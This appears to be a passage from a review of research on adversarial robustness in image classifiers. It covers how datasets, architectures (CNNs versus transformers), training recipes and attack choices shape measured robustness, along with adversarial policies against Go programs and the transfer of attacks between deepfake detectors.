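A network's vulnerability could come from the images in its dataset or from the task it is trained to do with them. To separate the two, Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, blended each CIFAR-10 photograph with an MNIST digit in equal parts. They trained some networks to name the object and others to name the digit.

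They used three architectures: LeNet (a small convolutional network), ResNet50, and a fully connected network with one hidden layer. They trained 20 networks of each architecture for each combination of data and task, without adversarial training, and used the same 20 sets of starting weights for MNIST as for CIFAR-10. They enlarged the MNIST digits to match the size and format of CIFAR-10 images so that they could keep each architecture the same.

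Because the networks' clean accuracies differed, Kunhardt and colleagues measured robustness by the area under the curve of accuracy against budget, divided by clean accuracy. If f(ε) is accuracy under attack at budget ε, and the budgets run from 0 to ε₁, the measure is:

R = (area under f between 0 and ε₁) / (f(0) · ε₁)

R is 1 for a network whose accuracy never falls, and 0.5 for one whose accuracy falls in a straight line to zero at ε₁. The table gives the average R of the fully trained networks, for budgets up to 0.3.

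| Images and task | ResNet50 | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Blended, digits | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10, objects | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Blended, objects | 0.08 | 0.02 |

LeNet gave the same order. On the same kind of blended picture, ResNet50's R was more than three times as high for digits as for objects. The task therefore affects R even when the images are matched, presumably because recognizing digits depends on bold strokes and recognizing objects depends on finer detail.

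The evidence that image content matters is less clear. Kunhardt and colleagues found that networks were less robust on blended images than on the originals, and attributed this to the blended images' greater complexity. But blending also halves the contrast of each component image. Ink and paper differ by 1 in an ordinary digit and by only 0.5 in a blended one, while the attacker's budget stays the same. Halving the contrast of the digits without adding photographs would have separated the two effects.

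R means little without the clean accuracy. A classifier that gave every image the same label would have an R of 1, because attacks couldn't lower its accuracy. R also depends on the range of budgets, which here extends to 0.3. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is only about a tenth of that, so most of the area comes from changes much larger than those in other CIFAR-10 experiments.

Kunhardt and colleagues also used only single-step FGSM attacks. Under stronger attacks, Schott and colleagues' ordinary MNIST network had 0% accuracy at a budget of 0.3, so the R values for MNIST are almost certainly too high. The order of MNIST and CIFAR-10 is more reliable, because adversarially trained networks tested with PGD show the same order.

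They trained networks on MNIST and then on CIFAR-10 to see whether any robustness carried over. R rose from 0.097 to 0.109 for LeNet, but fell from 0.139 to 0.115 for ResNet50 and from 0.034 to 0.032 for the fully connected network. An experiment with LeNet alone, even with all 20 starting points, would have misleadingly suggested that training on MNIST first makes networks more robust.

### The number of training images

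In the theory of Schmidt and colleagues, the number of examples that robustness needs also depends on the budget. For data with normally distributed noise, it grows roughly in proportion to:

ε² · √d

where d is the number of input values. Doubling the budget therefore quadruples the number of examples needed, and so does multiplying the number of input values by 16. The formula applies to moderate budgets, since below a certain size a single example is enough.

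They compared this with real images by training networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of digits from house numbers. For each subset they kept the best result over several network sizes and training budgets, so that the curves would depend more on the data than on any one network. On all three datasets, reaching a given level of robust accuracy took many more images than reaching the same level of clean accuracy. SVHN was large enough to show that clean accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did.

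Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 that resisted nearly all attacks on its training images but had only 47% robust accuracy on test images. They suggested that CIFAR-10 might be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly. Ding and colleagues' widest network had the same kind of gap between training and test robustness, which is consistent with that suggestion.

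Bartoldson and colleagues could test far larger training sets because they used generated images. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters and fitted the loss under attack with a formula of this form:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and E the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. The other letters are constants estimated from the training runs. Both B and E depended on how closely the generated images resembled real ones, so even with unlimited images, the loss would be higher if the images were less realistic.

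According to the fitted formula, the best earlier network, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training data. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore trained a network with 79 million parameters on more images, using the same amount of computation. The smaller network scored about one point higher under AutoAttack, at 71.59%. Their best network, trained on 500 million samples, reached 73.71%. That is far above the 47% of 2018, but the networks and the training recipe had also changed, so the additional images don't account for all of the gain.

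Much larger collections of real images don't give such a clear result. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compares 36 existing models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. It measures the attack success rate, which is how often a change to an image turns a correct answer into a wrong one. When the analysis included only the amount of training data, ten times more data was associated with an attack success rate about 3.2 points lower. But the models trained on more data also tended to be larger. When the analysis included model size as well, ten times more data was associated with a reduction of only 0.46 points, and ten times more parameters with a reduction of 12.5 points.

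This study compared finished models, which also differed in architecture, training method and data quality. DINOv2, trained on 142 million selected images, did slightly better than models trained on about 155 times as many. Among CLIP models with the same architecture, more data almost always went with greater robustness. The changes to the images included colour shifts, geometric masks and blur. They had no norm limit and did not use the models' gradients, so the results are little evidence of how many images a network needs to withstand PGD.

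### Properties that recur across studies

*It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) reviews 57 papers on how data affect adversarial robustness. The papers link robustness to the number of images, the number of input values, the distance between classes, how densely each class fills its region, wrong labels, and the mix of coarse and fine patterns. Xiong and colleagues note that most papers study one property at a time, although changing one often changes another. For example, removing input values also removes information that separates the classes.

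Four properties have predicted robustness in more than one study:

- Pixel values close to black or white go with greater L-infinity robustness. This has the strongest support, because Ding and colleagues varied it directly and Schmidt and colleagues' theory explains it. Schott and colleagues found no such gain under the L2 norm.
- More training images help on CIFAR-10, in the experiments of Schmidt, Ding and Bartoldson and their colleagues. On MNIST the benefit runs out early.
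- More input values go with less robustness in Schmidt and colleagues' theory and in Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' experiments on image resolution, though input size may not be the cause in the latter.
- A greater distance between classes goes with more robustness, but no single measure of it is standard.

Konz and Mazurowski (2024) also studied distance, in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*. They sampled 1,000 images from each dataset, found the two closest images with different labels, and divided 1 by the distance between them. They call the result label sharpness. It was typically about 2.5 times as high for medical scans as for everyday images, which is plausible because a small tumour can change the label of an otherwise ordinary scan.

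Konz and Mazurowski tested six convolutional networks on eleven datasets and found that robustness was lower where label sharpness was higher, and that networks trained on medical images were substantially more vulnerable. This agrees with the general trend Ding and colleagues found, though the two teams measured distance differently. But scans differ from photographs in many other ways, and Konz and Mazurowski's main experiments used at most 1,750 training images per dataset. Ding and colleagues' matched versions of MNIST are better evidence about cause, and they show that distance alone doesn't explain the differences in robustness.

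No property of the images can explain why networks trained on the same dataset differ so much. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, looked for an explanation in the networks. They started with images of random noise and adjusted each one until a network assigned it to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. They then estimated in how many independent directions the resulting images varied. For an ordinary WideResNet on CIFAR-10, the images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions. Real photographs of one class varied in only about 10 by the same measure.

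If the images that a network confidently calls "cat" fill nearly the whole space, a photograph of a dog is probably close to one of them. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 networks and found that those whose classes spread in fewer directions had higher robust accuracy. Adversarial training might produce both effects, so this correlation doesn't show that one causes the other. The ordinary WideResNet had 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, the dataset on which Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71%.

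## Experiments that change the architecture

Networks trained on the same images can still differ in architecture, training recipe and size. To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers would have to change only the architecture, as Ding and colleagues changed only the data. That is often impossible, because a recipe that works for one architecture can fail for another. This problem recurs in the dispute over whether vision transformers are more robust than convolutional networks.

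### Transformers and convolutional networks

Results from two 2021 studies favoured transformers. Shao and colleagues reported that convolutions seemed to make networks easier to attack. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that transformers performed better than convolutional networks on corrupted or unusual images, provided the transformers had first been trained on a very large image collection.

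Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) argued in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* that these comparisons were unfair. The convolutional network was usually ResNet-50, with about 25 million parameters, and the transformer was often ViT-B, with about 86 million. The models also differed in training data, length of training and augmentation (random changes to the training images).

Bai and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million parameters. After 100 passes through ImageNet without adversarial training, the two had almost the same clean accuracy, 76.9% and 76.8%. Under AutoAttack with an L-infinity budget of 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step, DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 17.8%. At the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, both scored 0%.

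They then used adversarial training at 4/255, and tested the networks at the same budget with 100 steps of PGD:

| Network | Optimiser and augmentation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | usual for convolutional networks | 66.8% | 32.3% |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | usual for convolutional networks | 67.4% | 40.3% |
| DeiT-S | usual for transformers | 66.5% | 40.3% |
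| DeiT-S | usual for convolutional networks | 59.9% | 31.9% |

With its usual design and training recipe, ResNet-50 was 8 points less robust than DeiT-S. Replacing its activation function, the function each unit applies to its input, closed the gap. The change was from ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, to the GELU used in DeiT-S, a smooth curve of similar shape. Bai and colleagues cite earlier work in which ReLU's corner weakened adversarial training. GELU also closed the gap under AutoAttack, raising ResNet-50's accuracy from 26.4% to 35.5%, level with DeiT-S.

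An activation function is part of a network's design, though Bai and colleagues describe this change as giving a convolutional network the transformer's training recipe. The recipes themselves never matched. ResNet-50's training collapsed with the transformer's optimiser and became unstable with its heavy augmentation. DeiT-S could train with ResNet-50's recipe, but then did 8 points worse than the ResNet with GELU. So neither recipe is fair to both networks. Researchers can give each architecture the best recipe they know, but then the result depends partly on how hard they looked for one.

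The experiment shows that the robustness gap between the two networks came from a component that either family can use. It can't show that the families are equally robust, because it included only one network from each.

The training recipe mattered more in another test, in which the attacker pasted up to four textured patches over at most a tenth of the image. Without adversarial training, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. DeiT-S had trained with augmentation that pastes part of one image onto another, which prepares a model for this attack. Training ResNet-50 with the same augmentation raised its accuracy to 49.1%.

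Bai and colleagues still found transformers better on corrupted and unusual images, and credited their attention layers, which let patches exchange information. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2022), written a year later by a team that included two of the same researchers, helped overturn that explanation with convolutional networks that did as well or better without attention. These networks cut the image into patches, used larger filters, and had fewer activation and normalisation layers. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) also found no clear winner among recent designs. Neither result concerns adversarial attacks, but both show that the effects of other differences between networks can easily be attributed to attention.

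### A ranking of 49 architectures

*Robust ART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) ranked transformers above convolutional networks for adversarial robustness, apparently contradicting Bai and colleagues. Its benchmark, RobustART, covers 49 published architectures, all trained on ImageNet with the same light augmentation, learning-rate schedule and 100 passes through the data. The optimiser again differed, because transformers failed to train with the one used for convolutional networks.

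The two studies mostly measured different things. The main ranking by Tang and colleagues covers networks without adversarial training, which withstand only tiny changes. The smallest L-infinity budget they tested was 0.5/255, an eighth of the usual one. At 2/255, the transformer ViT-B/16 had a worst-case score of 0.06% against all their attacks combined. Bai and colleagues also found the transformer ahead at a tiny budget without adversarial training. After adversarial training, the transformer and the ResNet tied at 4/255, but only when the ResNet used GELU.

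Tang and colleagues also scored robustness differently, as 1 minus the attack's success rate. One of their transformers scored 75.8% with a clean accuracy of 74.7%, so this measure evidently leaves out images that the network gets wrong without an attack. That favours less accurate networks, and ViT-B/16 had only 66.7% clean accuracy with the shared recipe, compared with 75.1% with a recipe designed for transformers. Counting the excluded images as failures doesn't reverse the ranking, though. It lowers ViT-B/16's worst-case score at the smallest budgets from 22.3% to about 15%, which is still above the uncorrected 9.6% of WideResNet-101, a convolutional network.

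The robustness ranking also changed with the attack and the perturbation budget. ViT beat ResNet under AutoAttack but lost to it under FGSM. Under PGD, DeiT beat the convolutional ResNeXt at 0.5/255 but lost to it at 2/255. An experiment with one attack at one budget could therefore have favored either transformers or convolutional networks, depending on which attack and budget were used.

Differences within a family can be just as large. WideResNet-101 and RepVGG-B3 are both convolutional, with nearly the same number of parameters and the same clean accuracy, but they scored 36.6% and 23.7% under PGD at 0.5/255. Swin, a transformer whose attention covers only a small window at a time, behaved more like a convolutional network. An experiment with one network per family could therefore have found either family more robust, depending on which two networks the researchers picked.

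### Twenty adversarially trained architectures

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, compared 20 architectures after adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes at 224×224 pixels. On each dataset, they used one training recipe for all 20. They trained the networks against L-infinity attacks at 8/255, then tested them on L1 and L2 attacks as well. (The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values.) An image counted toward worst-case accuracy only if the network classified it correctly under every attack.

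The networks ranged from 0.68 million to 55.85 million parameters. Liu and colleagues didn't equalise the sizes because, they report, simply doing so would make training collapse. Instead they picked out three pairs of similar size:

| Architecture | Parameters | AutoAttack, L-infinity | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt (convolutional) | 9.1 million | 42.7% | 12.2% |
| ViT (transformer) | 9.8 million | 38.0% | 29.2% |
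| ResNet (convolutional) | 23.5 million | 45.4% | 14.3% |
| ViTAE (transformer) | 23.2 million | 33.2% | 28.1% |
| DenseNet (convolutional) | 1.1 million | 44.0% | 19.5% |
| MLP-Mixer (neither) | 0.7 million | 31.8% | 27.4% |

In every pair, the convolutional network was more robust to the kind of attack it had trained against and less robust in the worst case. Liu and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks overfit to the attack used in training. Only two of the pairs include a transformer, since MLP-Mixer uses neither convolution nor attention. The pattern isn't uniform across all 20 architectures. The transformer PVTv2 had the highest worst-case score, 33.5%, but CvT, which also uses attention, had the lowest, 8.8%. VGG, an old convolutional design, beat several transformers with 25.3%.

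Liu and colleagues' most informative experiments varied a single architecture, CoAtNet, by building the last three of its four stages from either attention or convolution. Worst-case accuracy was 30.3% with attention in all three stages and 27.6% with convolution throughout, which is still almost twice ResNet's 14.3%. Attention may have contributed a few points, but it can't explain most of the difference between CoAtNet and ResNet.

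Patch size had a larger effect. PVTv2 normally cuts a CIFAR-10 image into patches 4 pixels wide. The table gives results for smaller patches and, for comparison, a convolutional network.

| Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, L-infinity | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVTv2, 4-pixel patches | 76.0% | 38.2% | 33.5% |
| PVTv2, 2-pixel patches | 83.8% | 44.0% | 31.2% |
| PVTv2, 1-pixel patches | 87.5% | 46.6% | 21.1% |
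| WideResNet | 89.5% | 44.1% | 20.9% |

With 1-pixel patches, PVTv2 is still a transformer, but its scores are similar to those of a WideResNet. Much of the apparent difference between transformers and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 therefore depends on how finely a network divides the image.

Another explanation, from Liu and colleagues, is that attention makes more of a network's weights nearly zero, and that this sparsity helps robustness carry over to new attacks. They tested it by adding a penalty that pushes a ResNet's weights toward zero. The penalty raised worst-case accuracy by about 2 points, but the gap between ResNet and some transformers was 10 to 20 points. Sparsity may help, but this is weak evidence that it is the main cause of the gap.

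The results also depended on the dataset. ViT's worst-case lead over ResNet was 4.7 points on ImageNet and 14.9 on CIFAR-10. On clean and corrupted images, adversarially trained convolutional networks did best on CIFAR-10, but some transformers overtook them on Imagenette. Liu and colleagues used lighter augmentation on Imagenette to avoid training problems, which may explain part of that reversal.

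### Size, pretraining and optimiser

Larger networks are often more robust, so if the architectures being compared differ in size, an effect of size can be mistaken for an effect of architecture. Borji (2022), in *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks*, trained 26 small convolutional networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, without adversarial training. On all three datasets, the average of clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose with the number of parameters and then levelled off. The trend weakened when Borji divided the scores by clean accuracy, so part of it arises because larger networks classify clean images better.

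In the 2025 comparison of 36 existing models, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with an attack success rate 12.5 points lower. If that trend applied to the early studies, ViT-B, with 86 million parameters, would have an advantage of nearly 7 points over ResNet-50 from size alone. This is only an illustration, because the attacks were different.

However, larger models are not reliably more robust. Tang and colleagues found that larger versions of EfficientNet, a convolutional family, were less robust to L-infinity attacks but more robust to L1 and L2 attacks. Larger EfficientNets also take larger images as input, so the effects of model size and input resolution can't be separated.

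Pretraining can reverse a comparison. Tang and colleagues trained some networks first on ImageNet-21K, a much larger version of ImageNet. On a test with common corruptions such as noise and blur, where higher is better, the scores were:

| Network | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 41.4 | 42.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 29.9 | 50.2 |

On corrupted pictures, the convolutional network is well ahead of the transformer without pretraining but well behind with it. Pretraining lowered worst-case robustness to adversarial attacks in both families, so a lead on corrupted pictures is weak evidence of robustness to attacks.

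The optimiser's effect also depends on the architecture. Switching from SGD to AdamW, the usual choice for transformers, raised the robustness of MobileNetV3, a small convolutional network, from 11.4% to 21.6% under PGD. The same switch made ordinary ResNets less robust in most tests. Using one optimiser for every network would therefore remove a difference between recipes but still favour some architectures.

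### Do rankings carry over between datasets?

Researchers could save a lot of computing by using CIFAR-10 to choose a robust architecture for large photographs, if the choice carried over. To test whether it does, *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, 2023) attacked every architecture in a fixed search space. These networks all repeat a small block with six connections, each of which is one of five operations: a large or small convolution, averaging, passing the input on unchanged, or nothing. The 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations produce 6,466 different networks.

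The search space came with networks already trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet16-120 (120 ImageNet classes shrunk to 16×16 pixels). None of the networks had adversarial training. Jung and colleagues attacked all 19,398 of them with FGSM, PGD, a stronger form of PGD called APGD, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients, using perturbation budgets from 0.1/255 to 8/255.

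They compared rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which considers every pair of architectures and checks whether two rankings put them in the same order. Without ties, it is:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means they are reversed. At 0, knowing which of two architectures is more robust on one dataset doesn't help predict which is more robust on the other. A value of 0.6 means that 80% of the pairs keep their order, out of about 20.9 million pairs for 6,466 architectures.

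The correlations between datasets were positive under single-step FGSM but close to zero or negative under the stronger attacks. An architecture that looked robust to PGD on CIFAR-10 was therefore no more likely than any other to be robust to PGD on CIFAR-100. At the larger budgets, this may be partly because networks without adversarial training keep almost no accuracy, so tiny differences determine their ranking.

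Architecture rankings also changed between attacks on the same dataset. On CIFAR-10, they were more similar across perturbation budgets for one attack than across different attacks. Jung and colleagues searched for the architecture with the highest accuracy under FGSM at 1/255. The best search method found architectures that averaged 69.1% under FGSM, almost the maximum in the search space, but 23.2% under APGD. The best architecture in the space reached 54.0% under APGD.

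*Robust NAS under adversarial training* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trained the same 6,466 architectures adversarially at 8/255, three times each on the same three datasets. This time, the rankings by average robust accuracy agreed closely between datasets. Since the architectures and datasets were the same, the training recipe probably made the difference, though the paper also used somewhat different attacks and averaged over them.

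Their CIFAR-10 results suggest why. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between two lists of ranks and also runs from −1 to 1. The attacks in this table have a budget of 8/255.

| Rankings compared on CIFAR-10 | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, ordinary and adversarial training | 0.977 |
| Accuracy under FGSM, ordinary and adversarial training | 0.931 |
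| Accuracy under PGD, ordinary and adversarial training | 0.382 |
| Clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD, ordinary training | 0.322 |
| Clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD, adversarial training | 0.985 |

After adversarial training, the architectures ranked almost the same under PGD as they did by clean accuracy. The datasets may therefore agree only because some architectures learn better than others on any images. Wu and colleagues found that a search guided by clean accuracy alone produced networks that averaged 47.8% accuracy under PGD, compared with 48.1% for a search guided by PGD accuracy and 48.2% for the best architecture in the search space.

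So within this search space, CIFAR-10 is a reasonable dataset for choosing an architecture to train adversarially on the other two datasets. It is less clear whether it identifies the best one, because a correlation over thousands of architectures mostly reflects the difference between good and poor ones, and on CIFAR-10 the clean and robust rankings agreed less well near the top. The search space also contains no transformers, and the images in all three datasets are no larger than 32×32 pixels.

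### A test outside images: Go

The board game Go provides a test of architecture without images or perturbation budgets. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, a convolutional program that plays better than any human. They trained another program to beat KataGo by playing legal moves. This attacker could query KataGo's network but couldn't see its weights. It won over 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength by leading it into a particular kind of blunder, although amateur players can beat the attacker.

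Wang and colleagues then tested the attacker, without further training, on two other strong convolutional programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Those rates are low, but the attacker loses to amateurs and would normally be expected to win practically no games against such opponents. Human experts who learned the strategy could adapt it to beat several of the programs consistently.

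All these programs probably shared a convolutional design, and KataGo's developer suggested that this was the cause. Convolutions process small neighbourhoods, so the network might have learned a local rule for judging groups of stones that fails when the groups are large. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network. They kept the recipe close to KataGo's and trained the transformer only on games against itself, so it couldn't have copied the weakness from a convolutional program.

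The original attacker won 2.5% of games against the transformer when the transformer examined 512 positions per move. After further training against the transformer, the attacker won 78%, even when the transformer examined 65,536 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the transformer plays at the level of top humans with half that much search.

One transformer with the weakness refutes the claim that only convolutional programs have it, but doesn't show that convolution has no influence. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would be safe. Without further training, the attack's success rate fell from 97% to 2.5% against the transformer, but it fell almost as far against other convolutional programs, so the drop isn't evidence that transformers are safer. Only further training of the attack showed how vulnerable the transformer was.

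Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is learning by self-play, which all these programs share. They also tested KataGo versions that had trained against such attacks. Newly trained attackers beat one of them in 56% of games and another in 42%, again at 65,536 positions per move. These rates are lower than the transformer's 78%, but the attackers had different amounts of training and the transformer was a weaker player, so the three figures can't be used to rank the defences.

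### Which findings survive a change of architecture

The most general findings held up best when the architecture changed. Without adversarial training, convolutional networks and transformers both fail almost completely at the usual ImageNet budget. Adversarial training helps both, as well as MLP-Mixer, whose worst-case score at 2/255 rose from 0.1% to 13.5% in Tang and colleagues' tests. The weakness in Go programs appeared in every architecture researchers attacked.

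Findings about which design is better generalized less well. Dropping an image's minor principal components helped a fully connected network but not a convolutional one, and the ranking of transformers and convolutional networks changed with the activation function, patch size, attack and budget. The evidence doesn't show that either family is more robust in general, but it does support narrower claims. For example, GELU improved ResNet-50's robustness to AutoAttack by about 9 points after adversarial training on ImageNet.

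## Whether attacks carry over from one model to another

An attack transfers when it is made against one model and also works on another. For example, the program that learned to beat KataGo also won a few games against Leela Zero. Attackers use transfer to attack models they can't inspect. Researchers also use it as evidence about what causes a weakness, because a weakness that many networks share is unlikely to be an accident of one network's weights.

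### How a transfer experiment works

The attacker has full access to one model, the source (often called the surrogate), and none to another, the target. A typical experiment has four steps:

1. Run a white-box attack such as PGD on the source and save the altered images.
2. Leave out the images that the target gets wrong even without an attack.
3. Give the target the altered versions of the remaining images.
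4. Report the share that the target now gets wrong. This is the transfer rate.

A high transfer rate shows that the two models share a weakness, provided that random changes of the same size do much less damage. If the rate is low, attacks made on this source rarely work on this target, but the target may be just as weak against attacks designed for it.

The gap can be very large, as *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) found with 60 networks that classify face pictures as authentic or manipulated. The networks combined six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training images. Mamede and colleagues altered 2,000 manipulated pictures, within an L-infinity budget of 8/255, to make each network classify them as authentic. They used a version of AutoAttack and a variant of Carlini and Wagner's attack that looks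 for changes that still work after the picture is slightly rotated, shifted or rescaled.

| Source of the attack | AutoAttack | Carlini–Wagner variant |
|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 99.8% | almost 100% |
| One other detector (average) | 7.2% | 19.5% |
| Any of the less similar detectors | 29.7% | 62.6% |
| Any of the 59 other detectors | 91.9% | 90.0% |

In the last two rows, a picture counts as a success if the attack on at least one source in the pool fools the target. The less similar detectors have a different architecture from the target and did not train on all of its manipulated pictures. When Mamede and colleagues pooled both attacks on these sources, the success rate was 64.5%. That is an upper limit for a real attacker, who would need feedback from the target to know which version worked. Some of the increase also comes from giving each picture 60 or 80 tries. Even so, the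 average of 7.2% is a badly misleading measure of robustness.

Mamede and colleagues also compared pairs of detectors matched on everything except one property. The table shows how much sharing that property raised the transfer rate, in percentage points.

| Shared by source and target | AutoAttack | Carlini–Wagner variant |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
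| Training images | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Architecture family only | 3.7 | 7.1 |

If they had used only AutoAttack, they would have concluded that architecture matters most and training images hardly matter. Under the other attack, pretraining and training images mattered most. They trained each detector only once, so they can't tell how much the rates would vary between training runs.

The choice of source model can also make an attack method look better than it is. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) examines the common practice of using one ordinarily trained ResNet-50 as the source. It reports that under this protocol a well-chosen source can produce high transfer rates by itself, so the protocol can overestimate genuine transfer.

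### The fragile-features claim

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues gave the best-known explanation of transfer in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They argued that images contain patterns that help predict the class but can be erased or reversed by a tiny change. People don't notice these patterns, but networks learn them because they improve accuracy. Networks trained on similar images would learn similar patterns, so an attack that alters those patterns would fool all of them.

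In their terms, a feature is a function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = −1 and y = +1, the definitions are:

useful: the average of y · f(x) is above zero

robustly useful: the average of [ the minimum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ) ] is above zero

A fragile feature (Ilyas and colleagues call it "non-robust") is useful but not robustly useful, so whether a feature is fragile depends on the perturbation budget ε.

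To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nearly every label looks wrong to a person:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, either at random or by taking the next class in the list. In CIFAR-10, for example, the class after "cat" is "deer".
3. Use PGD to alter the image slightly until the network assigns it to the target class.
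4. Label the altered image with the target class. The picture still looks like a cat, but its label is now "deer".
5. Train a new network on these altered images and labels only.
6. Test the new network on ordinary, unaltered images with their correct labels.

Ilyas and colleagues found that the new network classified many real images correctly. It should have learned nothing useful about them if the attack had only exploited faults in the first network. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, where random guessing is right 10% of the time. Their new network scored 62.0% when the target classes were random and 33.4% when the target was the class after the true one.

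The second figure is lower but more surprising. With random targets, the visible object gives no useful information about the label, so the network has little to learn from except the small changes. With the next class as the target, every cat is labelled "deer", so a network that learned to recognise cats by their shape would call every cat in the test set a deer and score 0%. The new network still got a third of the test images right.

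Ilyas and colleagues also did the reverse and tried to remove the fragile features. They built new training images that kept only what an adversarially trained network responds to, then trained an ordinary network on them. Crawford and colleagues repeated this too and tested the results with 100 steps of targeted PGD:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under attack, 3/255 | Under attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
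| Ordinary, original images | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary, rebuilt images | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |

Changing only the training images made the network far more robust at a perturbation budget of 3/255, which supports the claim that some of the vulnerability comes from the data. The gain almost disappeared at 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10.

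### Adversarial examples without useful features

The relabelling experiment shows that some adversarial examples contain useful features, but Nakkiran (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too* that others don't. Nakkiran changed the attack to make the source network choose the target class while keeping a group of identically trained networks on the original class. The resulting images fool the source network but don't transfer, and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, such a network scored 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with the next class as the target, about the same as guessing.

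This counterexample refutes the claim that all adversarial examples exploit predictive features, but it doesn't show how common each kind is. Crawford and colleagues estimated this for ResNet50 on CIFAR-10. They trained four more copies of the network from different random starts and measured how much each adversarial example changed the copies' average output. They then divided that change by the typical difference in output between unaltered images of the two classes. A value near 1 means that the adversarial example changes the copies' output about as much as a real change of class would, while a value below 0.1 means that it hardly changes their output.

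| Budget | Successful attacks with a value below 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

Most successful attacks at the smallest budget exploit something peculiar to one set of weights, but almost none do at the usual budget. Experiments at these two budgets would support opposite answers to whether adversarial examples are bugs or features, the question in Ilyas and colleagues' title. Crawford and colleagues found a similar pattern with ResNet18 on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. A training method that keeps the loss low even after small changes to the weights cut the share of successful attacks that depend on one set of weights from 64.3% to 27.8% at a budget of 1/255.

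The two types of adversarial example also respond differently to ordinary image changes. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts, 95.1% of standard PGD examples were still classified as the target class. Nakkiran's examples kept the target class only 3.9% of the time and returned to the correct class 85.7% of the time.

This measure can't show whether a pattern that fools all five networks comes from their architecture or their dataset, because the networks in each comparison share both. Including networks with a different architecture would help separate the two.

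Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, varied the learning method, which the original experiment had held fixed. Ilyas and colleagues had trained networks to predict labels. Li and colleagues also tried methods that learn from images without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of a picture. Fragile features were much less useful for these methods, whereas robust features remained useful. They concluded that fragile features are shortcuts that suit one way of learning, rather than generally useful properties of images.

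They also took the poor robustness of networks trained on rebuilt images as a sign that robust features alone may not be enough. Crawford and colleagues disagree. At 8/255, only 9.6% of successful attacks on such a network had a value below 0.1, so most seemed to exploit fragile features that the rebuilding had failed to remove. If so, the poor robustness reflects a flaw in the rebuilt dataset and doesn't show that robust features are insufficient.

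Ilyas and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 contains fragile patterns that predict the class and that standard attacks exploit them. This finding has held up well, but it is weaker as a general explanation of vulnerability, because the share of attacks it explains changes with the attack's budget and the usefulness of the patterns changes with the learning method.

### Transfer between convolutional networks and transformers

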